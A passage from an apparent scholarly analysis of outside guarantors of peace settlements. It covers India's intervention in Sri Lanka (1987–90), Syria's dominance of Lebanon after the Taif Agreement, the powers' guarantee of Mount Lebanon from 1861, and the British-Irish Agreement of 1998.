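Officials can also lower a standard that too few people meet. So few Timorese police passed the 2010 promotion exam that officials cut the pass mark from 60 to 50 percent, which made about 60 percent of officers eligible for promotion. The UN had agreed to return policing to the Timorese one district at a time, as the police in each became ready. In practice, Timorese officers were already doing most of the work, and the formal handover finished on 27 March 2011, the anniversary of the Timorese force's creation.

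## How did India go from guarantor to combatant in Sri Lanka?

In East Timor, fighting broke out after the UN's troops had left, but in Sri Lanka the guarantor itself became a combatant. India sent soldiers in July 1987 to oversee a ceasefire and collect weapons from Tamil rebels, and by October they were at war with the strongest rebel group. They left in March 1990, after the rebels and the Sri Lankan government had joined forces to get rid of them.

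### India arms the rebels, then mediates

About three-quarters of Sri Lankans are Sinhalese, most of them Buddhist. Tamils, who are mostly Hindu, live mainly in the north and east. After independence in 1948, Sinhalese politicians took the vote from Tamils whose families had come from India to work on plantations, made Sinhala the only official language and settled Sinhalese in areas that Tamils considered their homeland. Anti-Tamil riots killed hundreds of people in July 1983. Armed groups demanding a separate Tamil state then grew quickly, and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, became the most powerful.

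India had more than 50 million Tamils of its own, nearly all in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi needed the support of the state's politicians. From August 1983, India's foreign intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing (RAW), trained and equipped up to 20,000 Tamil guerrillas, according to Scudieri's US Army monograph *The Indian Peace-Keeping Force in Sri Lanka, 1987-90*. India wanted influence over both the rebels and the Sri Lankan government, but it did not want the rebels to win, because a Tamil state next door might encourage separatists at home.

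Rajiv Gandhi, who succeeded his mother in 1984, began mediating between the Sri Lankan government and Tamil militants in 1985 and gave up in February 1987. The Sri Lankan army then advanced on Jaffna, the main Tamil city. In June India, which had already armed the militants, coerced the government into stopping its offensive by airdropping relief supplies there without Sri Lanka's permission.

### The accord of July 1987

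Gandhi and President J. R. Jayewardene signed the Indo-Sri Lanka Accord in Colombo on 29 July 1987. The northern and eastern provinces would merge under one elected council and one chief minister, with elections by the end of the year. Voters in the east would decide by the end of 1988 whether to stay in the merged province, though the president could postpone that referendum. India promised to "underwrite and guarantee the resolutions" (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, *Indo-Lanka Accord*, 1987).

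A ceasefire was to start within 48 hours of the signing, and the Tamil militants had to surrender all their weapons within 72 hours after that. The Sri Lankan army only had to return to its barracks. The militants would therefore disarm within five days in return for a council that would not exist for months.

The accord was vague about what Indian troops would do. An annex let Sri Lanka's president invite them to "guarantee and enforce the cessation of hostilities", but did not mention seizing weapons. In another clause, India promised military help on request if any militant group rejected the terms. The day after the accord was signed, Gandhi told parliament that Jayewardene had asked for troops to ensure both the ceasefire and the surrender of arms (Parliament of India, *Indo-Sri Lanka Agreement*, 1987). According to Crenshaw's *Democracy, commitment problems and managing ethnic violence*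 (2000), India also assured Sri Lanka that it would disarm the Tigers by force if necessary. The force's commander, however, thought his job was only to keep order where the Sri Lankan army had withdrawn.

The Tigers did not sign the accord. The historian K. M. de Silva claims that Sri Lanka insisted on excluding them, and that India agreed in order to secure its own foreign-policy aims. J. N. Dixit, India's envoy in Colombo, recalled that the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, did not want to sign at first but later changed his mind. Within the Sri Lankan government, Jayewardene's prime minister, Ranasinghe Premadasa, and half the cabinet opposed the accord.

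### From collecting weapons to storming Jaffna

Many Tamils welcomed the Indian Peace Keeping Force as liberators. Prabhakaran agreed to a token surrender of arms, and the Tigers handed over their worst equipment and buried the rest. India did not know how many weapons they had. Rajasingham (2002) writes in *Sri Lanka* that India had also selected nearly 500 exiled fighters from rival Tamil groups for new weapons training shortly before the accord was signed. If the Tigers knew about this, they had a defensive reason to keep their guns. But they also used the guns to attack those rivals and to drive Sinhalese and Muslim civilians out of mixed areas.

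In September the Tigers organised protests against the Indian force. Thileepan, one of their political leaders, went on hunger strike in Jaffna and died on 26 September. India had meanwhile offered the Tigers control of an appointed interim council if they would later take part in elections, but the Tigers pulled out after a dispute over the appointments.

In early October the Sri Lankan navy caught 17 Tigers, including senior commanders, with smuggled weapons. Most of them, 15 by Scudieri's count, killed themselves in custody on 5 October. The Tigers then rampaged across the north and east, and on 8 October they captured and killed five Indian commandos. Gandhi and Jayewardene agreed that Indian troops should now disarm the Tigers by force.

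Depinder Singh, the general responsible for the operation, later wrote, with the benefit of hindsight, that he had wanted to cut the Tigers' supply routes rather than launch an assault. He had expected an assault to start an insurgency in which India would take the place of the Sri Lankan government. The cabinet overruled him.

The assault on Jaffna began on 11 October. Planners had allowed four days for it, but it took 15. Helicopters first landed about 130 men near the Tigers' headquarters, but the Tigers had intercepted Indian radio messages and were waiting. They wiped out a platoon of 30, and Prabhakaran got away. Indian commanders had limited the use of aircraft and heavy weapons to spare civilians, but relaxed the limits as their losses rose. One report put civilian deaths at 1,000. The surviving Tigers escaped into the jungle and fought on as guerrillas.

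India fought this second war with divided aims. RAW kept negotiating with the Tigers while the army fought them, and Scudieri claims that RAW also kept training them. Boats still carried arms from Tamil Nadu, where local politicians and some of the police supported the Tigers. The army could not tell whether it was supposed to destroy the Tigers or push them into accepting the accord.

### How many troops, and how many deaths?

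Dixit estimated that India had four divisions and two independent brigades in Sri Lanka by the end of 1987. At full strength, these units would have had about 84,000 soldiers. The Indian government admitted to 50,000, while Indian commentators put the peak closer to 100,000. The lower figure is possible because the first units to arrive were 30 to 50 percent short of men, and the higher one because more troops may have come later.

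India's defence minister put the official toll at 1,157 killed and 3,009 wounded (Press Information Bureau, 2001). Scudieri counts 1,115 dead and The Tribune reports 1,171. Crenshaw's figure of about 1,500 looks too high. The battle for Jaffna killed 319 Indian soldiers, and total deaths had reached 511 by 17 July 1988, according to a ministerial answer (Rajya Sabha, *IPKF Personnel killed Injured in Sri Lanka*, 1988). More than half the deaths came after the first year, when India held Jaffna and was supposedly winning.

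Estimates of Tamil deaths are much less certain. Ilankai Tamil Sangam (2007), a Tamil diaspora association, puts civilian deaths at more than 7,000.

### India loses both sides

India went ahead with the provincial election in November 1988, although the Tigers boycotted it and some moderate Tamils wanted Sri Lanka to transfer powers first. Sri Lanka asked 20,000 officials to staff the polls and, according to Dixit, none agreed. Indian troops opened 324 of the 576 polling stations. Sri Lanka's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) describes the election as held under "very unsatisfactory conditions". A party friendly to India took office under Varatharaja Perumal. His government had few powers and little money, and many Tamils saw it as an Indian tool. India raised a Tamil force to protect it, but conscription made that force unpopular too.

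Premadasa won the presidency in December 1988. The following June he publicly demanded that the Indian troops leave by 29 July, the accord's second anniversary. Gandhi replied that one party could not cancel a bilateral agreement, and that neither disarmament nor power-sharing was complete. Premadasa answered that India was there by invitation and had promised only security, and that sharing power with the Tamils was Sri Lanka's business. The accord contradicts his account of India's promise, because India had guaranteed all its resolutions, including those on the provincial council. His case on the troops was stronger, because the annex allowed them only at the president's invitation.

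Premadasa's government had already opened talks with the Tigers, and it supplied them with weapons to use against India's Tamil allies. Gamini Jayawickrama Perera, a former minister under Premadasa, admitted this (Ada Derana, *Fmr Minister acknowledges Premadasa govt. gave weapons to LTTE*, 2020). The former Tiger commander known as Karuna said he had collected the weapons himself (Ada Derana, *I was the one who collected weapons supplied to LTTE*, 2020). Testimony in the Colombo Telegraph describes at least 1,000 rifles and several hundred thousand rounds of ammunition. Premadasa reportedly told his defence secretary that the weapons were meant to neutralise the Tamil force India had raised.

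As the Indians withdrew, members of that force fled or fell victim to the Tigers, and Perumal went into exile in India. The last Indian troops left on 24 March 1990. That year the Tigers resumed their war against the Sri Lankan government, partly with weapons it had given them. In May 1991 a Tiger suicide bomber killed Rajiv Gandhi, who was campaigning to return to office.

### Why did the guarantee fail?

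Scudieri calls the Tigers' lack of wholehearted cooperation the accord's fatal flaw. They had not signed it, so they could reject its terms without breaking any promise, and they had never given up their demand for a separate state. Yet their signature might have changed little, since UNITA signed two agreements in Angola and kept fighting after both. If Prabhakaran would accept nothing short of independence, he was what Stedman calls a total spoiler, and no power-sharing deal would have satisfied him.

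Poor intelligence explains the scale of India's losses better than it explains why India went to war. RAW had trained the Tigers for years but had lost its agent among them, and the army underestimated their numbers, discipline and weapons. Better information might have persuaded the cabinet to try Singh's slower plan, but it would not have made the Tigers disarm.

India's own aims did more damage. In letters exchanged alongside the accord, Sri Lanka agreed to respect Indian security concerns, which gave India a reason to settle with Colombo without the Tigers' agreement. De Silva thinks Gandhi also needed a political triumph after losing several state elections, though Dixit denies that this influenced Gandhi. The two governments negotiated quickly and in secret, and India sent in its army at a few hours' notice.

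These aims should have made India a good guarantor by Walter's standards. It had a strong interest in the outcome, far more than 10,000 troops and a visible willingness to fight. Sri Lanka therefore counts against the view that those conditions are enough. Walter found that every guaranteed settlement succeeded, but her study could not have included Sri Lanka because it covered wars that had ended by 1990, and this one lasted until 2009.

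### Disarming the party you have promised to protect

India had to protect the Tamils and also disarm the Tigers, by force if they refused. Once it attacked the Tigers, they had little reason to trust its protection.

In a hypothetical version of the Tigers' choice, disarming is worth 50 to them if India delivers safety and self-rule and 10 if it does not. Keeping their weapons is worth 35 if India leaves them alone and 15 if it attacks. Before the assault, they think an attack is 20 percent likely.

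| Situation | Chance that India delivers, in the Tigers' view | Value of disarming | Value of keeping weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the assault | 50 percent | 30 | 31 |
| After the assault, trust unchanged | 50 percent | 30 | 15 |
| After the assault, trust lost | 10 percent | 14 | 15 |

The assault makes resistance more painful, which would be enough to make the rebels surrender if it left their trust unchanged. But it can also make surrender look more dangerous, in which case they keep fighting.

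India could have let the Tigers keep some weapons until the council had real powers, much as RENAMO kept running its own regions in Mozambique, but Sinhalese leaders would not share power while the Tigers were armed. According to Crenshaw, India had to disarm the Tigers to win Sri Lankan support for Tamil self-rule, and it had to deliver self-rule to justify disarming them. The five-day deadline ruled out exchanging weapons for powers in stages, which might have eased this problem, though either side could have stalled.

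The joint task best explains how India became a combatant. It was especially dangerous because the Tigers were required to disarm but had not agreed to. Support for the Tigers in Tamil Nadu and divided command help explain why India could not win the war.

### What is left of the accord

The accord's main legacy is the Thirteenth Amendment to Sri Lanka's constitution, which parliament passed in November 1987 to create elected provincial councils. The referendum on the merged province never took place, and in 2006 the Supreme Court ruled the merger invalid. The amendment is still in force, but no province has had an elected council since 2019.

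In June 2026 Prime Minister Harini Amarasuriya ruled out provincial council elections under the existing voting system, according to Lanka Newspapers' *PM Harini Rules Out PC Elections Under Old System* (2026). The Election Commission returned the money set aside for them the next month, Lanka Newspapers reported in *Election Commission Hands Back Provincial Council Election Funds Amid Ongoing Delays* (2026).

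The government's plans for provincial council elections were still unclear in November. On the 10th its spokesman said that it did not intend to hold them piecemeal and would wait until parliament agreed on a voting system (Ada, *පළාත් සභා මැතිවරණය කෑලි වලට තියන්නේ නෑ*, 2026, in Sinhala). On the 22nd, Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Plans Provincial Council Elections for Mid-2027* (2026) reported that the government had told the commission it would hold them in four provinces, including the north and the east. A parliamentary committee on the voting system missed its September deadline and now has until 17 December to report.

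## How did Syria turn its guarantee into control of Lebanon?

Syria stayed in Lebanon for almost 15 years after the civil war ended, whereas India lost the support of both sides in Sri Lanka and withdrew within three years. The Syrian army had been in Lebanon since 1976, and the 1989 peace settlement gave it the job of helping the Lebanese state regain control of the country. Syria used that role to run Lebanese politics until April 2005.

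### The bargain at Taif

Lebanese members of parliament met in Taif, Saudi Arabia, in October 1989 and accepted terms that the Arab League had proposed. *The Taif Agreement* (1989) replaced the old six-to-five ratio of Christian to Muslim seats with an equal split and moved executive power from the president to the cabinet. The president could still chair cabinet meetings but could not vote, and major decisions such as the budget or a new election law needed the approval of two-thirds of the ministers. All militias had to disband and give their weapons to the state within six months.

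The state was too weak to take those weapons alone, so Syrian forces would "thankfully assist" it for "a set period of no more than 2 years", after which the two governments would "decide to redeploy" them to the Bekaa valley in the east. The clause had several loopholes, but according to MEES's *The Political Scene* (1989), the deputies accepted it almost unchanged, and Saudi diplomacy won only minor concessions from Syria.

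| What the clause provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The two years start once Lebanon has a new president and cabinet and has written the reforms into its constitution | Any delay in the reforms postpones the deadline |
| Syrian troops then move to the Bekaa | The Bekaa is in Lebanon, and the clause gives no date for leaving the country |
| Troops may also stay at other points "if necessary" | A joint committee that includes Syria chooses the points |
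| The two governments will agree how many troops stay and for how long | Nothing follows if they never agree |
| A committee of three Arab states will help with that agreement if the two governments "so wish" | Either government can keep the committee out |

Every stage depended on a Lebanese government independent enough to insist that Syria withdraw. Syria had not signed the agreement, which only the Lebanese deputies had approved.

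Lebanon's president signed the constitutional reforms on 21 September 1990, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *Taif Accord*, so the two years ended in September 1992. In 2004, Kofi Annan wrote in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 1559 (2004)* that, as far as he knew, the two governments had never concluded the agreement on troop numbers and duration.

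### Aoun, the Gulf crisis and the treaty of 1991

General Michel Aoun, a Maronite and former army commander, rejected the Taif Agreement because it did not make Syria leave. He held the presidential palace and a Christian enclave of about 500,000 people in and around Beirut. Refworld's *Aoun's Departure Chronology* puts his forces at about 15,000 men and those of Elias Hrawi, the president elected under the agreement, at 10,000. Syria had about 40,000 troops in Lebanon. Hrawi blockaded the enclave but could not take it alone, so his government came to depend on the Syrian army, which it was eventually supposed to send home.

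Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 gave Syria its opportunity. Iraq had been arming Aoun, and the United States wanted Syria in its coalition against Iraq. Al Majalla's *How Bush gave al-Assad the green light to neutralise Aoun and Geagea* prints Syrian records of exchanges between Syria and the United States that year. In June an American envoy called Aoun's departure essential. On 7 October the American ambassador said that the United States wanted Aoun to step down but would not give "a green light" for force, mainly because Iraq might exploit an attack. Syria's vice-president replied that Lebanon's leaders had understood that the Americans had no objection.

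Syria insisted on a formal Lebanese request, and Hrawi's cabinet made one. On 13 October Syrian aircraft and artillery attacked the enclave, and Aoun fled to the French embassy.

The magazine's documents do not fully support its headline. They show that the United States asked for a result, discouraged the obvious means of getting it, and left Syria to draw its own conclusion. Two weeks after the assault, the White House press secretary, Fitzwater (1990), called for the removal of all foreign forces from Lebanon but threatened no penalty. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Saturday, October 27, 1990* reports that other officials said they had neither approved nor disapproved, and that Aoun's removal was the only promising solution. Rubin, writing that autumn for the Washington Institute, an American research organisation, complained that the United States was going to war over one small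 country while accepting Syrian domination of another.

The Arab League was in no state to restrain Syria either. The Los Angeles Times' *Overshadowed, Lebanon Battles Instability* reported that the dispute over Kuwait had split the League's members almost in half and that its top officials had resigned.

In May 1991 Hrawi and Syria's president, Hafez al-Assad, signed a treaty that effectively made Syria's role permanent. The text (United Nations, *Treaty of Brotherhood, Cooperation and Coordination*, 1992) repeats the redeployment clause without adding a date for withdrawal. It creates a Supreme Council of the two countries' leaders, whose decisions bind both, and a committee of ministers to plan joint measures against unrest in either country. A separate security agreement followed four months later. The treaty treats the two states as equals, even though Syria had an army in Lebanon and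 Lebanon had none in Syria. The Los Angeles Times commentary *Reading Between the Treaty Lines* called it at the time a classic "unequal treaty".

### How Syria ran the country

Syria left Lebanon's presidency, cabinet and parliament in place and exercised control through them. The Taif Agreement had made this easier by dividing power among a Maronite president, a Sunni prime minister and a Shia speaker, who often needed someone to settle their disputes. Bahout notes in *The Unraveling of Lebanon's Taif Agreement* (2016) that many critics thought the drafters had deliberately left the agreement's rules vague to suit Syria.

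Syrian intelligence officers did much of the arbitrating. *Letter dated 24 March 2005 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 2005) contains the findings of a UN mission led by Peter FitzGerald, an Irish police officer. FitzGerald was satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that Syrian Military Intelligence played a key role in Lebanese politics and helped to manage, and perhaps directly supervised, the country's security services. One security official told him that the president and prime minister of the early 2000s had needed outside mediation "on a daily basis".

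Bahout describes how Syria used this position for its own diplomacy. Rafik Hariri, a Sunni businessman with Saudi backing who first became prime minister in 1992, led Lebanon's reconstruction. Hezbollah, a Shia party with its own army and Iranian support, fought the Israeli troops who still occupied the south. When Syria's relations with the West and Saudi Arabia were good, pro-Syrian ministers let Hariri's projects through. When Syria's talks with Israel stalled, Hezbollah's attacks escalated, and foreign governments had to ask Syria, which Bahout calls an "arsonist-firefighter", to calm things down.

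Syria also shaped who sat in parliament. The Taif Agreement called for large electoral districts based on Lebanon's governorates, so that candidates would need votes from several religious communities. According to the Washington Institute, Syria redrew some districts to help its allies in 1992 and 1996. For the 2000 election, Lebanon ignored the rule altogether and used 14 districts drawn under the supervision of Ghazi Kanaan, Syria's intelligence chief in Lebanon.

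The constitution allowed a president one six-year term, but in 1995 parliament extended Hrawi's, and he stayed until 1998. His successor was the army commander, Emile Lahoud, whose term was later extended too. Bahout considers Lahoud the choice of Assad's son and heir, Bashar.

Most militias disarmed, but Hezbollah kept its weapons because the government classed it as a national resistance movement. This made some sense while Israel occupied the south, but Hezbollah still ran checkpoints there four years after Israel withdrew in May 2000. By contrast, Samir Geagea, who led the main Christian militia, promised in July 1990 to withdraw his fighters and weapons from greater Beirut, and later went to prison. The Civil Society Knowledge Centre's *Syria in Lebanon* argues that the postwar amnesty left room to prosecute people who threatened the new order.

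Syria also profited. Bahout writes that its elite made enormous sums by protecting the reconstruction business. *Syria — June 2005* (2005), a report by the Catholic aid agency CNEWA, says that more than 600,000 Syrian workers went home after the army left, which deprived Syria of foreign currency. Their wages are evidence that Syria had an economic stake in Lebanon, but not that it plundered the country. *Syria after Lebanon* (2005), an article in the hawkish Middle East Quarterly, also accuses the regime of laundering money and forging dollars there.

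### How Syria lost Lebanon

After Israel withdrew, more Lebanese politicians asked why Syria had not. Hafez al-Assad died in June 2000 and Bashar succeeded him. Syria cut its force from 35,000 to about 14,000 between 2001 and 2004, according to Arab News' *Syria Pulls Back More Troops in Lebanon Amid Global Pressure* (2004), but its intelligence officers stayed.

In 2004 Bashar al-Assad decided to keep Lahoud in office for three more years. This required the votes of Hariri's bloc in parliament, but Hariri and Lahoud could barely work together. Several people told FitzGerald that Assad had threatened to "break Lebanon over the heads" of Hariri and the Druze leader Walid Jumblatt if they resisted. Their accounts matched almost word for word, but all came from Hariri, so they do not corroborate one another. Assad would not meet the mission to give his own version.

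The UN Security Council responded to the planned extension on 2 September with Resolution 1559, which called on all remaining foreign forces to leave Lebanon and all militias to disarm. The record of the UN Security Council's *5028th meeting* (2004) shows nine votes in favour and six abstentions. Lebanon's representative asked the sponsors to withdraw the text, since Syrian troops were there at his government's request. Pakistan abstained partly because Lebanon, whose sovereignty the resolution defended, had not complained. The American ambassador, John Danforth, said Syria had threatened Lebanese members of parliament. He accused it of violating the "spirit and clear intent" of the Taif Agreement rather than its terms, which had let Syria stay.

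A Syrian spokesman gave the standard defence in MEED's *Withdrawal not linked to UN resolution, says Syria*: "If they say they do not want us, we will go." The day after the UN resolution, the Lebanese parliament voted 96 to 29 for the extension. Hariri's bloc voted for it, and he resigned soon afterwards.

On 14 February 2005 a bomb in central Beirut killed Hariri and about 20 other people. The United Nations' *UNIIIC report on Hariri assassination* found "converging evidence" of Lebanese and Syrian involvement, but its findings were interim. In 2020 a UN-backed tribunal convicted a Hezbollah member, Salim Ayyash, in his absence and found no direct evidence that Syria was involved.

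Many Lebanese immediately blamed Syria. The pro-Syrian prime minister, Omar Karami, resigned on 28 February amid protests. On 5 March, Assad promised to pull his troops back to the border. Hezbollah organised a large rally in support of Syria on 8 March, and the opposition held a larger rally of its own on 14 March. The United Nations' *First semi-annual report of the Secretary-General to the Security Council* (2005) records Syria's statement that the last troops had left by 26 April, which a UN team later verified.

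Syria moved only about 3,000 troops in the first month after Resolution 1559, but withdrew its whole force within ten weeks of the bombing. The killing and the protests therefore probably mattered more than the resolution, although because of it foreign governments were already making the same demand as the protesters. The Supreme Council created in 1991 remained in place until October 2025, when the two countries suspended it after Bashar al-Assad had fallen from power (Wehbe, 2025, *Suspending the past*).

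### Did Syria keep the peace?

Syria's defenders can point out that Lebanon had no civil war between October 1990 and April 2005, when the Syrian army left, and that violence and political deadlock followed. Assassins killed a series of politicians and journalists. Hezbollah and Israel fought a war in July 2006. When Lahoud's extended term ended in November 2007, parliament could not agree on a successor for six months. In May 2008 Hezbollah responded to a government decision it opposed by sending gunmen into the mostly Sunni districts of western Beirut. Bahout, though very critical of Syria, attributes much of the disorder to the loss of an outside regulator.

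The opposing claim is that Syria had kept the Lebanese from settling their own disputes. Trouble after 2005 would be expected under either claim, so the details are more useful for deciding between them. The victims of the assassinations were opponents of Syria and its allies, so the killings are hard to explain as the result of old sectarian hatreds that Syrian troops had been holding down. Hezbollah could overrun western Beirut because it was the one large militia that had not disarmed under Syrian supervision. The rival parties had little practice in choosing a president without instructions from Damascus.

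Syria was not responsible for all of this. Hezbollah had Iranian money and a large following, and might have kept its weapons anyway. Crisis Group's *Lebanon* (2005) observed that the sectarian divisions, corruption and deadlock that had first drawn Syria in remained after it left. But Syria had been given 15 years to help the Lebanese deal with these problems.

Qatar brokered an end to the 2008 crisis. The parties agreed on a president, and Hezbollah and its allies got enough cabinet seats to block major decisions. The Lebanese still needed an outside mediator, but no foreign army had to return. The terms rewarded the armed side. Syria had kept the peace while it was there, but it made its own departure dangerous by managing the internal arrangements itself and leaving unfinished the disarmament that Walter expects a guarantor to see through.

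### Strong enough to enforce, strong enough to rule

The troop numbers in October 1990 show why the power to enforce an agreement is hard to separate from the power to rule. Aoun had 15,000 men, Hrawi had 10,000 and Syria had 40,000. If all soldiers were equally effective, an outsider would need more than 15,000 to beat whichever side broke an agreement, and more than 25,000 to beat both together. A force of 20,000 could therefore enforce the terms but could not rule against united opposition, while Syria's force was large enough to do both.

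Even the force of 20,000 is safe only if the two sides would unite against it. If they stay enemies, it can ally with one to crush the other and then dominate the survivor. Once disarmament has cut each side to 2,000 soldiers, any force of more than 4,000 can overpower both together, so a guarantor that carries out the settlement successfully can more easily abuse its position.

By balancing one community against another, Syria protected its own position as well as the peace. Unlike India's opponents in Sri Lanka, Lebanon's Christians, Jumblatt's Druze and Hariri's Sunnis were slow to unite against Syria. They did so only in the winter of 2004–05, and even then the main Shia parties stayed on Syria's side.

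Better drafting could have removed some of Syria's excuses. The Taif Agreement could have set a date for Syria's full withdrawal and let outsiders verify it, as the UN did in 2005. Enough soldiers from other countries might also have helped. In 1976 the Arab League placed Syria's troops in a joint force with those of five other states, but Syria supplied about 27,000 of the 30,000 soldiers, so the others were too few to restrain it.

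The most promising restraint on Syria was pressure from governments whose goodwill it wanted, since Bahout's account shows that Hafez al-Assad adjusted his conduct in Lebanon to his relations with the United States, France and Saudi Arabia. The obvious time to apply that pressure was September 1992, when the two years ran out and the war over Kuwait had been won. But the United States by then hoped for peace between Syria and Israel, and accepted Syria's hold on Lebanon as a concession toward it. Hrawi's government was in no position to object because it owed its control of Beirut to Syrian troops.

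## When has a guarantee by several powers held?

Five European powers oversaw the government of Mount Lebanon, the mountainous core of today's Lebanon, from 1861. Italy joined them in 1873, and the arrangement lasted until the First World War. These guarantors kept one another from taking control of the territory the way Syria later took control of Lebanon. In Northern Ireland, Britain and Ireland have jointly backed a power-sharing agreement since 1998. Both places had serious crises, but neither returned to civil war under its guarantee. Cyprus also had several guarantors and did much worse, so the number of guarantors alone cannot explain the difference.

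### The war of 1860

The European powers' first attempt at a settlement in Mount Lebanon, then part of the Ottoman Empire, failed. Maronites and Druze fought a civil war there in 1841. The next year the ambassadors of Britain, France, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed with the Ottoman foreign minister to split the area into a northern district under a Maronite governor and a southern one under a Druze governor. Akarli's *The Long Peace* (1993) describes how the powers' consuls in Beirut each took up a different community's cause. France backed the Maronites and Britain the Druze, while Austria and Russia courted the smaller Christian churches. Neither governor had much authority, and many Maronites in the south still lived under Druze lords.

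In the spring of 1860 a few skirmishes grew into a war that killed about 15,000 Christians. Ottoman troops failed to stop the Druze attacks, partly because they were unwilling to fight fellow Muslims. Mobs then attacked the Christian quarters of Damascus.

The Ottoman foreign minister, Fuad Pasha, arrived with troops and severely punished the officers and officials who had let the killing happen. The powers agreed in August that up to 12,000 European soldiers could go to Syria, and France landed a force in Beirut. The force probably did little to end the war. *Amid Rebellion, Invasion and Revolution*, an article in an undergraduate journal, notes that Fuad had already restored order, and treats the massacres as France's justification for an occupation. The French troops left in June 1861, and according to the encyclopedia entry *Beyoglu Protocol*, Fuad had given them no excuse to do more.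 But their presence made the other powers suspicious of France, and it showed the Ottomans that another massacre might lead to another intervention.

### The Règlement Organique

A commission of the five powers, chaired by Fuad, met in Beirut from October 1860. Its members were at first more concerned with their own governments' interests than with the inhabitants. After months of talks they agreed that Mount Lebanon should be a single unit, without the city of Beirut. On 9 June 1861 the powers and the Ottoman government signed a protocol approving Mount Lebanon's new constitution, the Règlement Organique.

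The constitution put Mount Lebanon under a Christian governor whom the Ottoman government appointed with the powers' approval. He had to be an Ottoman subject from outside the district, a rule that Libnanews (2026) explains as a way to keep any large Maronite or Druze family from taking power directly. The Christian majority got a governor of its own religion, the Druze avoided a Maronite ruler, and the sultan kept an official who answered to him. France and Britain each had less reason to fear that the other's client would hold the post. The first governor, Davud Pasha, was an Armenian Catholic with a three-year term, which the powers and the Ottomans later extended by five years.

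The 1861 text gave each of six religious communities two seats on a council that advised the governor. The 1864 revision kept 12 seats but divided them unequally.

| Community | Share of population, 1866–68 | Council seats from 1864 |
|---|---|---|
| Maronite | 57.5 percent | 4 |
| Greek Orthodox | 13.6 percent | 2 |
| Druze | 12.5 percent | 3 |
| Greek Catholic | 8.6 percent | 1 |
| Shia | 4.2 percent | 1 |
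| Sunni | 3.4 percent | 1 |

The Maronites had far fewer seats than their numbers justified, but the voting rules partly made up for this. Village headmen chose the councillors. In the district of Jazzin, which elected a Maronite, a Druze and a Sunni, most headmen were Maronite, so all three candidates needed Maronite votes.

The council's main power was over money. The Règlement capped taxes at 3.5 million piasters, and the Ottoman treasury had to cover any shortfall in the ordinary costs of government. The cap could rise only if the governor, the Ottoman government and the council all agreed. A locally recruited police force kept order, and the governor had to consult the council before calling in Ottoman regular troops from neighbouring provinces.

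### Why it lasted for half a century

Akarli calls these years the longest period of internal peace in modern Lebanese history. The first challenge to the settlement came from Yusuf Karam, a Maronite leader in the north who resisted Davud's taxes and apparently hoped that France would help him become governor. France was the Maronites' patron, but it and the other powers backed Davud. Karam went into exile, returned in 1864 and raised armed bands, but Ottoman troops had contained the revolt by March 1866. A French warship then took Karam away.

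French restraint did not last. In 1878 the governor, Rüstem Pasha, expelled a Maronite bishop whom he accused of stirring up sectarian trouble, and the French and British representatives in Beirut supported Rüstem. But the government in Paris worried that Britain would gain if the Ottoman Empire broke up, and decided that it must not alienate the Maronite Church. In 1883 France blocked Rüstem's reappointment.

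France could remove a governor more easily than it could choose one. The sultan turned down several candidates before he and the powers settled on Vasa Pasha. Vasa tried to work with the French consul but ended up resisting him much as Rüstem had. In 1902 the French embassy insisted on one candidate, but the sultan got another appointed. France got its choice in 1907, when the other five powers supported it. The sultan and several foreign governments all had to accept the governor, so usually no single patron controlled the post.

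The Ottomans had the strongest interest in keeping Mount Lebanon quiet. They feared that serious disorder would bring back foreign troops, as in 1860, and give France a way into Syria. They therefore paid heavy subsidies to the new government until their own finances failed in the 1870s. Even when they used force against Karam, they gave orders to avoid complaints at home or abroad. Akarli attributes much of the peace to this caution.

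Demilitarisation mattered less to the peace than one might expect. The local police force was small, with only 930 men in 1913. Ottoman regulars rarely entered, and the rules discouraged the governor from calling them in. But many civilians had guns, and Akarli writes that disarming them remained a problem throughout the period. The regulars could also arrive quickly from Damascus or Beirut, and Rüstem used them to prevent clashes between Druze and Maronites during the Russo-Ottoman War of 1877–78.

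Some of the peace had little to do with the guarantee. Fuad's punishments had broken the Druze leadership, leaving the Druze little chance of starting another war. Taxes were low, and emigrants sent money home.

Akarli's interpretation is open to dispute because he relies mostly on Ottoman archives, in which governors defended their own records and blamed French consuls for their troubles. John Spagnolo and Meir Zamir give more weight to French influence. The two accounts are compatible on one important point, since Spagnolo's French documents also show Paris turning against Rüstem. Ussama Makdisi objects instead that the new regime made religion the basis of politics. Akarli replies, in effect, that quotas brought the communities together by making them share offices and seek each other's votes, but he concedes that the system never produced a shared political identity.

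### When the guarantors went to war

In 1912 the powers and the Ottomans revised the Règlement again, strengthening the council and opening two Lebanese ports to international shipping. Two years later the Ottoman Empire entered the First World War on the side of Germany and Austria-Hungary, against Britain, France and Russia. The guarantors were now at war with one another, so they could no longer protest together, and a French threat meant little to a government already fighting France. Ottoman commanders imposed military rule and abolished the council. The last governor appointed with the powers' approval resigned in 1915, and the Ottomans then cancelled the protocols.

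Events after the war support the view that rivalry had restrained the guarantors. France had helped to guarantee Mount Lebanon's autonomy for half a century, but it took control once no other power was willing to stop it. Britain and France settled their differences over the Middle East in the autumn of 1919, and French troops replaced British ones on the Lebanese coast. In June 1920 seven councillors, a majority of the restored council, declared their support for full independence, appealing to the right of self-government that the Règlement had guaranteed. French forces arrested them on the road to Damascus, and a military court sentenced them to deportation.

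### The British-Irish Agreement of 1998

About 3,500 people died in the Northern Ireland conflict known as the Troubles, which began in the late 1960s. Unionists, mostly Protestant, wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, while nationalists, mostly Catholic, wanted a united Ireland. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998, the two sides share a government led by a first minister and a deputy first minister with equal powers. Neither can hold office without the other, so the largest party on either side can bring the government down by withdrawing.

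On the day Northern Ireland's parties reached their agreement, Britain and Ireland signed a separate treaty, the British-Irish Agreement, and attached the parties' agreement to it. Both governments promised to support the parties' agreement and, where appropriate, carry it out. Northern Ireland would remain British unless a majority there voted to leave, and both governments would have to legislate for a united Ireland if voters on each side of the border chose one. Whichever state was sovereign would have to govern with "rigorous impartiality". Ireland dropped its constitutional claim to the territory, and Britain agreed to write the European Convention on Human Rights into Northern Irish law.

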